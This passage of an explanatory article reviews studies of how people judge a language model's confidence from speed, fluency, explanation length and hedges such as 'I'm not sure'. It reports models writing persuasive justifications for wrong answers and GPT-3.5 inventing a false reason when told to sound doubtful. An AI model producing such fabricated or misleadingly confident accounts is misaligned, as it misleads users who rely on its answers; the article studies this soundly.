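A hesitation can have causes other than ignorance, though. *The Role of Fillers* (Barr, 2010) cites research in which hesitations affected listeners' judgments of a speaker's certainty, honesty, comfort with the topic and difficulty producing the sentence. Doubt and dishonesty can sound alike. In a 2021 study by Louise Goupil and co-authors, listeners judged both from largely the same pattern of pitch, loudness and duration. The employee's colleague may pause because he has forgotten the date, or because he missed the deadline for the break clause and doesn't want to discuss it.

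### What speed and polish depend on in a model

People say "um" to fill the silence while they search for a name. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so its uncertainty doesn't cause a similar delay. When it states the month a lease ends, "June" appears just as quickly whether the model gives it a probability of 99%, or 40% with "July" at 35%. Uncertainty doesn't make the grammar worse either, because the model learned to write smooth sentences separately from learning when any particular lease ends.

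The time a user waits is roughly

waiting time = queue + time to read the prompt + (number of tokens × time per token)

Suppose a company's computers run a language model at 50 tokens a second. A 25-token answer then takes half a second to write, and a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. If demand halves the speed, both take twice as long. These times don't depend on whether the answer is right. A small exception arises when the operator has a smaller model draft several tokens for the larger one to check. Predictable wording then arrives faster, but a popular misconception can be as predictable as a fact.

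Reasoning models are a more important exception. They usually write more steps on harder questions, so a long wait can be a sign that the answer is wrong. In a 2025 study of mathematics problems, Marthe Ballon and colleagues found that the models' accuracy generally declined as their reasoning grew longer, even after accounting for the difficulty of the question.

How much of one depends on what else causes waits. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and takes more than 30 seconds on 30% of the questions it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. After a long wait, the chance that the answer is right is

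(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 67%

Now suppose heavy demand also delays half of the answers that would otherwise have been quick. Long waits accompany 65% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the chance that an answer is right after a long wait is 0.52 / 0.68, or about 76%. A long wait now gives little warning of a wrong answer, and a user can't tell whether a difficult question or a busy server caused it. A company can also change how waiting time relates to accuracy by altering how long the model reasons by default.

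Some products display the model's reasoning, often as a summary, so users can judge an answer by more than how long it took. Hesitations in the reasoning are a poor guide to the model's confidence. Gani and colleagues found that training on long worked solutions filled one model's text with self-questioning while its internal confidence rose slightly. The content of the reasoning is more useful, at least to someone who knows the subject. A property lawyer who reads "the notice period is three months, so she must write by March" can check the notice period. A reader who can't check the steps can judge little beyond how thorough they look.

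### How readers judge a model's explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), measured how well readers can judge answers from the accompanying explanations. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022), Google's PaLM 2 (2023) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024), which the paper calls GPT-4o although it is a smaller model. Newer models have replaced all three.

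The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one. If a model gave the four letters 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, its confidence in C would be 0.4/0.8, or 50%. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it each question with the model's answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the rescaled probability of "true" as its confidence.

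The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write with different degrees of certainty. The last column below uses only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

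| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were a much better guide. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

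The evidence that readers trusted the models too much is less consistent. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, readers' calibration error was about twice the model's, mostly because readers were overconfident. For GPT-4o mini, the two errors were close, and the model was somewhat underconfident.

The choice of questions may also have exaggerated readers' overconfidence. To cover all levels of confidence, the researchers included a much larger share of difficult questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

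A likelier reason for that is the prompt used to get the explanations. It gave the model its own answer and asked why it had chosen it, so the model justified wrong answers as well as right ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something similar happens without such a prompt, because a model that has produced an answer tends to continue with text that fits it. They compare this to people's tendency to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it. They also suggest that human raters reward detailed, persuasive explanations during training.

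#### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure".

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The answer was the same in every version, so longer explanations did not make it more accurate. Readers were also no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with none (AUC 0.57).

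Length is a more reasonable clue to knowledge when the writer is a person than when it is a model. Someone who knows nothing about leases will struggle to write 115 sensible words about break clauses, and will spend time trying. A model takes a few seconds to write that many words, and by the formula above, the time depends on the word count, not on the model's knowledge of leases.

#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

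Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings for "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, for "I am somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and for "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

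With matched wording, readers were better calibrated for all three models and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between readers and the model. Results were similar in a further experiment, in which 81 people read explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure.

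These improvements are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure the improvements, and no participant used a system whose wording followed its confidence throughout. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

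Asking a model to sound unsure can also make it say false things. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered "velocity" when asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities, and ended by giving another option as the correct answer. Readers of such an explanation lose confidence because of both the hedge and the invented reason for it. A person told to sound doubtful about something she knows might also invent reasons, but a system that hedges by this method would do so routinely.

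Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not make their answers more accurate, because a person can doubt an answer without knowing a better one, though outside an experiment the employee could check the lease.

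### Slow people and slow machines

People also draw conclusions from how long a machine takes to respond, but not always the same ones they would draw about a person. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. The algorithms in these studies were forecasting programs, not language models.

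In one study, 486 people imagined working as sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They saw sales forecasts for six products. The descriptions said that three forecasts had come quickly, for instance "immediately", and three slowly, for instance "after a long pause". Participants then rated how accurate each forecast was likely to be, from 1 to 7:

| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
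|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness improved the colleague's rating by about a point and a half and lowered the algorithm's by about a fifth of a point. Participants thought that a slow source of either kind had put in more effort, but they gave only the colleague credit for it. Most thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a person (81%) and easy for an algorithm (79%).

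This seems to contradict Brennan and Williams, whose slow speakers appeared to know less. The task probably explains the difference. People expect to recall the name of a capital city immediately or not at all, so a delay suggests doubt. A sales forecast takes work, so an instant one suggests the colleague didn't do any. Efendić and colleagues found a similar reversal when they told participants how hard each forecast was. When there was little information, participants considered slow forecasts more accurate than quick ones, whoever made them. When there was plenty, they preferred quick ones in one version of the study and had no clear preference in the other.

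The effect on algorithms was small and did not always appear. It was not statistically significant in those two versions, which had 100 participants each. In another study, participants who read that the source had average expertise considered slow forecasts more accurate than fast ones, whether they came from algorithms or people.

The gap in quality ratings between slow and quick algorithms grew with repetition. Some participants saw 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was always quick, and others saw the same predictions from one that was always slow. On the first prediction, the slow algorithm scored 4.33 out of 7 for quality and the quick one 4.77. By the last, the slow one had fallen to 3.96 and the quick one was still at 4.74.

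Response speed also influenced choices with money at stake. In a final study, 200 people saw 12 real football predictions, each with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Of their 600 picks, 63.5% were quick predictions, even though the researchers had assigned the times at random. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league, than among British participants. People seem to rely more on speed when they know less about the subject, which is also when they are likely to consult a machine.

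How users interpret a chatbot's delay depends on how difficult they think the question is for it. A 30-second wait may look like a fault if they expect a lease question to be easy, or like diligence if they believe the program is working through a hard problem. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* discusses the second possibility and warns that people who equate a longer wait with quality may trust slower systems too much.

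A company can choose how long its software takes to respond. In *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić suggests that, because forecasting software tends to be more accurate than people, managers adjust its response time so that staff trust it more. That could help staff who distrust good software, but they could not then use the delay to judge any particular forecast.

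### Hesitation in synthetic voices

Designers can also add "um" to a system's speech. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings in a synthetic voice that said "um" and "uh". Google explained that some of these sounds covered moments when the system was still processing. Those sounds accurately signaled a delay, but not doubt about what the system was about to say.

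Listeners interpret fillers in synthetic speech much as they do in human speech. In a 2022 experiment by Ambika Kirkland and co-authors, people rated how confident a synthetic voice sounded while the researchers varied its fillers, pitch and speed. Inserting a filler reduced perceived confidence the most, and higher pitch and slower speech reduced it further.

A voice assistant could in principle hesitate only when its repeated answers to a question disagreed, and a listener could then interpret the pause much as she would a colleague's. If a designer adds fillers only to make the voice sound natural, or if the model copies them from recordings of people, the listener will hear doubt where there is none and miss real doubt in sentences that the voice delivers smoothly.

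### Fluent people who are wrong

Eloquent people mislead their listeners too. A practised salesman can fluently describe a product he has never used. Listeners also commonly underrate people who speak haltingly. In-Mind's *When conversations flow* discusses a film about a British king with a speech impediment, whose public judged his ideas partly by how fluently he expressed them. Fluency has never been a reliable sign of knowledge, and some of the difference between people and chatbots is a matter of degree.

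Much of that difference arises because the salesman is fluent only about what he has rehearsed. If the employee asks how the warranty interacts with her lease, he will probably slow down, change the subject or say that he needs to check. A chatbot can answer that question and the next ten just as fluently. Asking for more detail often exposes a person who is bluffing, but a chatbot may only produce a longer explanation. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment found longer explanations more convincing whether or not the answer was right.

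When a person tries to remember a date, searching for the answer causes a delay, which takes effort to hide. A language model without a reasoning stage takes the same time per word whether it would give the same answer every time or change it on the next attempt. Its uncertainty is present in the token probabilities but does not affect the pace or grammar of its answer. Reasoning models narrow this difference because they write extra steps on hard questions, which lengthens the wait.

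Some of the contrast comes from comparing speech with writing. If the colleague had replied by email, he could have tidied up his sentences, and the employee would not have heard him pause either. But a long, careful email would still have taken him part of an afternoon, and he would have been less likely to write one about a lease he had never read.

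## How confident people assume a machine to be

People who ask a chatbot a question may already have an idea of how sure it will be. Attributed confidence is how sure an observer thinks a speaker or system is. It can differ from the observer's own confidence in the answer, since someone can see that a colleague is certain and still think he is wrong. To test whether people attribute more confidence to machines, researchers have to keep the behaviour the same and change only whether it appears to come from a person or a machine.

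### Identical choices by people and machines

For *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments on how confident people think other people and machines are. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. In the first experiment, 113 people looked at pairs of noisy black-and-white images and chose the one that hid a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot make the same kind of choice. After each choice, they moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how confident the person or robot seemed.

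The researchers generated both sets of choices from the same statistics, based on people who had done the task earlier, so the robot was as accurate and as quick as the person. It still seemed more confident. The result was similar in three further experiments, but not in one about emotions:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find the hidden pattern | 45.7 | 54.2 |
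| 2 | 109 | The same, with fast, machine-like timing | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 56 | The same, with a "computer algorithm" | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 59 | Say which country has more (or fewer) people | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

In the second experiment, both the person and the robot had the accuracy of a neural network and answered in about a quarter of a second. The third experiment removed their pictures, so only the labels differed. The gap therefore doesn't depend on a drawing of a robot or on humanlike timing. It was smallest, at four points, in the general-knowledge task, which is the closest of the tasks to what people ask chatbots.

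Participants also paid attention to the choices themselves. In the first experiment, correct choices got an average rating of 55 and wrong ones 45. Easier images raised the ratings of correct choices and slightly lowered those of wrong ones. People's confidence in their own choices follows the same pattern, presumably because they often notice their mistakes on easy items.

Confidence ratings fell by about 9 points for the person and 11 for the robot with each unit of delay, apparently a second. In the study by Efendić and colleagues, participants thought a colleague's slow sales forecasts were more accurate than his quick ones. The two findings could both be right, because a person who takes longer to answer can seem both less sure and more careful.

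The gap between robot and person was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more choices, but did not disappear. It was also larger for people who had watched the person first. Both patterns suggest that participants arrived with a belief about machines and partly revised it after seeing the robot's mistakes.

In the fifth experiment, 52 people made their own choice, saw an adviser's choice and could then switch. The adviser disagreed with them 36% of the time, and they switched in about 30% of those cases. In a statistical model of the results, the odds of switching were about four times as high when the adviser was an algorithm (e^1.37 ≈ 3.9), although it was no more accurate than the human adviser. Participants did not rate the advisers' confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that they switched because the algorithm seemed surer.

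#### Emotions, and beliefs about accuracy

When the task was to name the emotion on a face, participants' ratings of the person and the algorithm did not differ significantly overall. Participants gave a higher rating to whichever they watched second. The algorithm got 71 and the person 67 when the person came first, and the person got 73 and the algorithm 69 when the algorithm came first. Some participants said afterwards that the person's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have improved their opinion of the algorithm.

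Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to whichever source they expect to be more accurate. They showed 57 people the choices of two algorithms and revealed whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then saw new choices from both algorithms without feedback, and this time both were right 65% of the time. Participants rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1.

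This is good evidence that expected accuracy raises attributed confidence. But a 25 percentage point difference in observed accuracy changed the ratings by less than 4 points, while ratings of machines and people differed by 8 to 12 points in the pattern tasks. Either people believe machines are far better than people at finding patterns, or something besides expected accuracy makes machines seem sure. Colombatto and Fleming think beliefs about accuracy and a general tendency to see machines as confident probably both contribute.

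#### What the tasks leave out

The machines in these experiments chose between options but wrote nothing, so participants, unlike chatbot users, had no hedges or explanations to interpret and could not ask a follow-up question. The labels "robot" and "computer algorithm" may also bring to mind something more mechanical than a chatbot. The researchers registered the experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people who have since used chatbots every day may have different expectations.

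The machines were also about as accurate as the participants, whereas a chatbot can often answer questions that its user can't. The experiments thus measure an assumption that people may bring to a conversation. They don't show how much "I think so" would lower the confidence people attribute to a chatbot, or whether the effect would be the same for a colleague.

### What people expect of machines

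Many people assume that machines follow fixed rules and have no moods, interests or biases. Communication researchers call this the machine heuristic. This assumption could make a machine seem confident as well as objective, since people don't expect a rule-following device such as a pocket calculator to be unsure of its answers. It fits language models poorly, because they can give different answers to the same question.

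Research on automated aids describes a related expectation that machines will work almost perfectly. Mistakes then damage a machine's reputation more than a person's, because people expect other people to make them. This could help explain algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as people's tendency to stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and to punish them more harshly than they would a human adviser.

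Other studies found the opposite, including a 2019 paper in which Jennifer Logg and co-authors reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. They called this algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot of an algorithm at first and are then more disappointed when they see it fail. But the machines in Colombatto and Fleming's pattern tasks kept part of their advantage although they were wrong roughly a third of the time. Participants received no feedback on individual choices, so the mistakes may have been hard to spot.

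People can also expect more of a machine than of a very capable person. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants predicted that help from AI would speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but that help from a highly intelligent person would speed up only 5. On average, they expected AI to save 68.5 seconds. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. Although these predictions were about speed, they show how much the word "AI" can raise people's expectations before they have seen the system work.

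### From one success to the next

People also form expectations from what they have seen a system do. They can reasonably infer that a person who solves a hard problem will solve an easier one of the same kind.

Suppose half of all accountants are strong and half are weak. Strong ones answer 95% of easy tax questions and 70% of hard ones, while weak ones answer 70% and 10%. An unknown accountant then has an 82.5% chance of answering an easy question. If she first answers a hard one, the chance that she is strong rises from 50% to

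0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%

and her chance on the easy question rises to about 92%. If she instead fails an easy question, the chance that she is strong falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. Her chance on a hard question falls from 40% to about 19%.

This reasoning works only if the same questions are hard for everyone. Language models often succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) uses the term "human projection" for people's tendency to apply this reasoning to AI anyway.

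In one study, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had failed it. A further 1,133 people then predicted how well either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10 percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, they lowered their predictions by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. They therefore expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, which it did not. They also became more optimistic about ChatGPT after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and more pessimistic after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

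#### The cost of the wrong inference

In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to either humans or an AI system and learned whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The expected numbers of right answers were:

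| Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | AI | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |
| Humans | Humans | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |

When the AI system had a name and its answers appeared as if being typed, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% made the best choice. A humanlike presentation seems to encourage people to judge a system as they would a person, even after 60 rounds of feedback.

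The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes that Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had made in real conversations. Some saw mistakes a person might make, and others saw stranger ones. The researchers illustrate the difference with a parent who asks which car seat to buy. A person might mistakenly answer with advice on where to install it, but recommending baby food would be a stranger mistake. Other parents had judged both kinds of answer in the experiment equally useless.

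Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so a strange mistake was a poor guide to the chatbot's quality. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain why some studies find algorithm appreciation and others find aversion, because people expect too much after an impressive success and too little after a silly mistake.

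#### Better models, less predictable failures

A more capable model can serve its users worse if they can't tell where it will fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers, but one who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If she then asks the same number of questions about each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

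To study such inferences, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so people did not generalize from everything to everything. The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict people's revisions, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight other models. They scored each estimate as

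yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the estimated belief that it would be right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. A user with a given α would rely on a model only when her belief was at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. These are the average scores for three of the models, rescaled so that the maximum is 1:

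| Model | 50% needed | 90% needed | 99% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 did best of the eight models when errors mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But the evidence for that ranking is thin, because at 99% the models differed by only 0.013, on a sample of 500 question pairs.

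The scores show more robustly that, for all eight models, seeing one earlier answer did little to warn people about wrong answers. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

ChatGPT 3.5 and all the models that Vafa and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models fail less often, but that doesn't show whether people can predict the remaining failures more easily. People also project more than their sense of difficulty onto models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's.

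A more recent experiment casts doubt on how much projection affects behaviour. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids were only slightly lower after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference was not statistically significant.

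The tool's errors may have been easier to learn from than a chatbot's. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, so they could notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams and adjust. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' ratings of AI's usefulness to them more than errors on complex ones. When a system's failures follow an obvious pattern, people may therefore be less likely to assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for the system.

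If people attribute more confidence to a machine they expect to be accurate, as Colombatto and Fleming found, projection should also affect how confident they assume it is. When a chatbot explains a difficult break clause well, the employee may assume that it is sure of the date on the first page. This is an inference, because none of the studies of projection measured attributed confidence.

### Compared with a nurse or a scientist

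In the experiments so far, the human alternative was usually an anonymous participant. People who seek advice often choose between a chatbot and a professional. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 adults in the United States read conversations about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing. For each participant, the advice in all three came from the same source: a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In reality, the researchers had drafted the conversations with ChatGPT and edited them. The ratings of the advice below cover cholesterol and chest pain:

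| | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse did better than the two AI sources on every measure, and the AI sources did not differ significantly from each other on any. Participants still rated all three above the midpoint for competence and benevolence. What the advice said mattered about as much as who gave it. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate advice that went against it scored 3.12. Participants also saw the AI sources as no less politically biased than the nurse, although most saw no bias in any of them.

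Participants who were sceptical of doctors and medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (r = 0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that an AI nurse may appeal to these people because it seems to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment.

A German experiment from February 2024 tested the machine heuristic more directly. Its 1,059 participants read an exchange about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with identical answers from either a chatbot or a professor. The researchers expected the chatbot to seem more objective and therefore more trustworthy, but participants rated the professor higher on both. On scales from 1 to 7, trustworthiness averaged 5.64 for the professor and 5.11 for the chatbot, and the credibility of the information averaged 5.38 and 4.96. Ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness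 were closely related, so people may value objectivity without believing that machines have more of it than scientists.

### Do the findings conflict?

A source can seem more confident than another and still be less credible. Suppose a reader believes that a chatbot is 90% sure of its advice, but that it is right only 70% of the time when it is that sure. She also believes that a nurse is 80% sure of the same advice, and that the nurse is right 85% of the time at that level of confidence. The chatbot seems more confident to the reader, but she has more reason to follow the nurse. Neither the American nor the German experiment measured how confident the source seemed, so their results don't contradict the finding that machines seem more confident than people.

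That distinction can't explain everything, because Colombatto and Fleming's participants also rated machines as more trustworthy and more competent in the pattern and general-knowledge tasks, and took their advice more often. A likelier reason for the difference is that the studies compared the machine with different kinds of people. An anonymous participant has no known qualifications, while a nurse has a licence and a professor has a title. People could therefore consider a chatbot more reliable than a stranger and less reliable than an expert without changing their opinion of chatbots.

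The tasks also differed. People expect machines to be good at finding a pattern in noise, whereas advice about chest pain may require judgment about a particular patient. When Colombatto and Fleming used a task that relied less on measurement, naming emotions, the machine lost its advantage in confidence and its overall advantage in trustworthiness and competence. Their participants also judged a person and a machine one after the other, while each reader in the health experiments saw only one source, so the contrast was more obvious in the pattern tasks.

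A direct test would show readers the same paragraph about a lease, presented as the work of a new colleague, a property lawyer or a chatbot. Readers would rate how sure the writer seemed and, separately, how likely the answer was to be right. If the kind of person the chatbot is compared with explains the difference, readers should rate its answer as more likely to be right than the colleague's but less likely than the lawyer's. They could still rate the chatbot as the most sure of the three.

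## What people do when a machine states doubt, and when it does not

If a chatbot tells an employee, "I'm not sure, but the lease seems to end in June," the employee can ignore the hedge, trust the answer less, or check the lease. How people respond to a hedge depends partly on its wording. How much it helps them depends on whether the chatbot hedges on answers that are actually wrong, and on whether people can check those answers.

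### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants could use any other source, including the links in each answer.

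One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random. A fourth group saw no AI answers. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models:

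| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly either, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is fairly weak.

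The hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. On questions the AI got wrong, plain answers cut accuracy by 31.7 percentage points compared with no AI, and first-person hedges restored 14.8 of those points. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate overall, but the AI was right on only half of the yes-or-no questions, no better than chance, so this result is weak evidence about more accurate systems.

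Random hedges helped even though they gave no clue to which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check. Checking tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. In the first-person group, participants said they had relied on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group, which did about as well as people who never saw a hedge. The reasons participants gave for the AI's doubt fit this pattern. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. Limitations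 in the system give people more reason to doubt its other answers than one hard question does. But these figures come from exploratory analyses with wide margins of error.

A few participants suspected other motives. One thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability, and another that they were meant to make the system seem more human. People also look for motives, such as tact, when a person hedges, but with software they have to guess at the motives of the company that made it.

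Participants were least willing to use the system again when it hedged in the first person. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that judges its product by how many users return might therefore remove first-person hedges, even though they improved users' accuracy the most.

### Trusting less, or choosing better

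A hedge can lower trust in every answer, or it can help people choose which answers to accept. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Two warnings might change this as follows:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Warning that lowers trust in everything | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
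| Warning that improves choices | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With the general loss of trust, people avoid 6 errors but lose 24 correct answers, while with better choices they avoid 10 errors and lose 4 correct answers. Overreliance falls in both cases, so a study also has to report what happened to the correct answers.

Kim and colleagues' participants were better at choosing which of the AI's answers to agree with when it hedged in the first person. With no hedges, they agreed with 88.5% of its right answers and 67.0% of its wrong ones, a gap of 21.5 points. With first-person hedges, the gap was 38.0 points.

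Random hedges would probably do harm in a more accurate system, though. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability *a* and these effects stay the same, a hedge changes accuracy on average by

15.2(1 − a) − 11.7a

which is positive only when *a* is below about 57%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, a randomly placed hedge would lower accuracy by about 9 points.

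A good system therefore needs to hedge mainly when it is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much this matters, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces, then places its choice where the person can't see. The study put 210 people in that person's place. They read the conversation up to one of the AI's moves, rated how confident the AI sounded, and said whether they would accept the move. The AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

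Each participant saw one of five versions:

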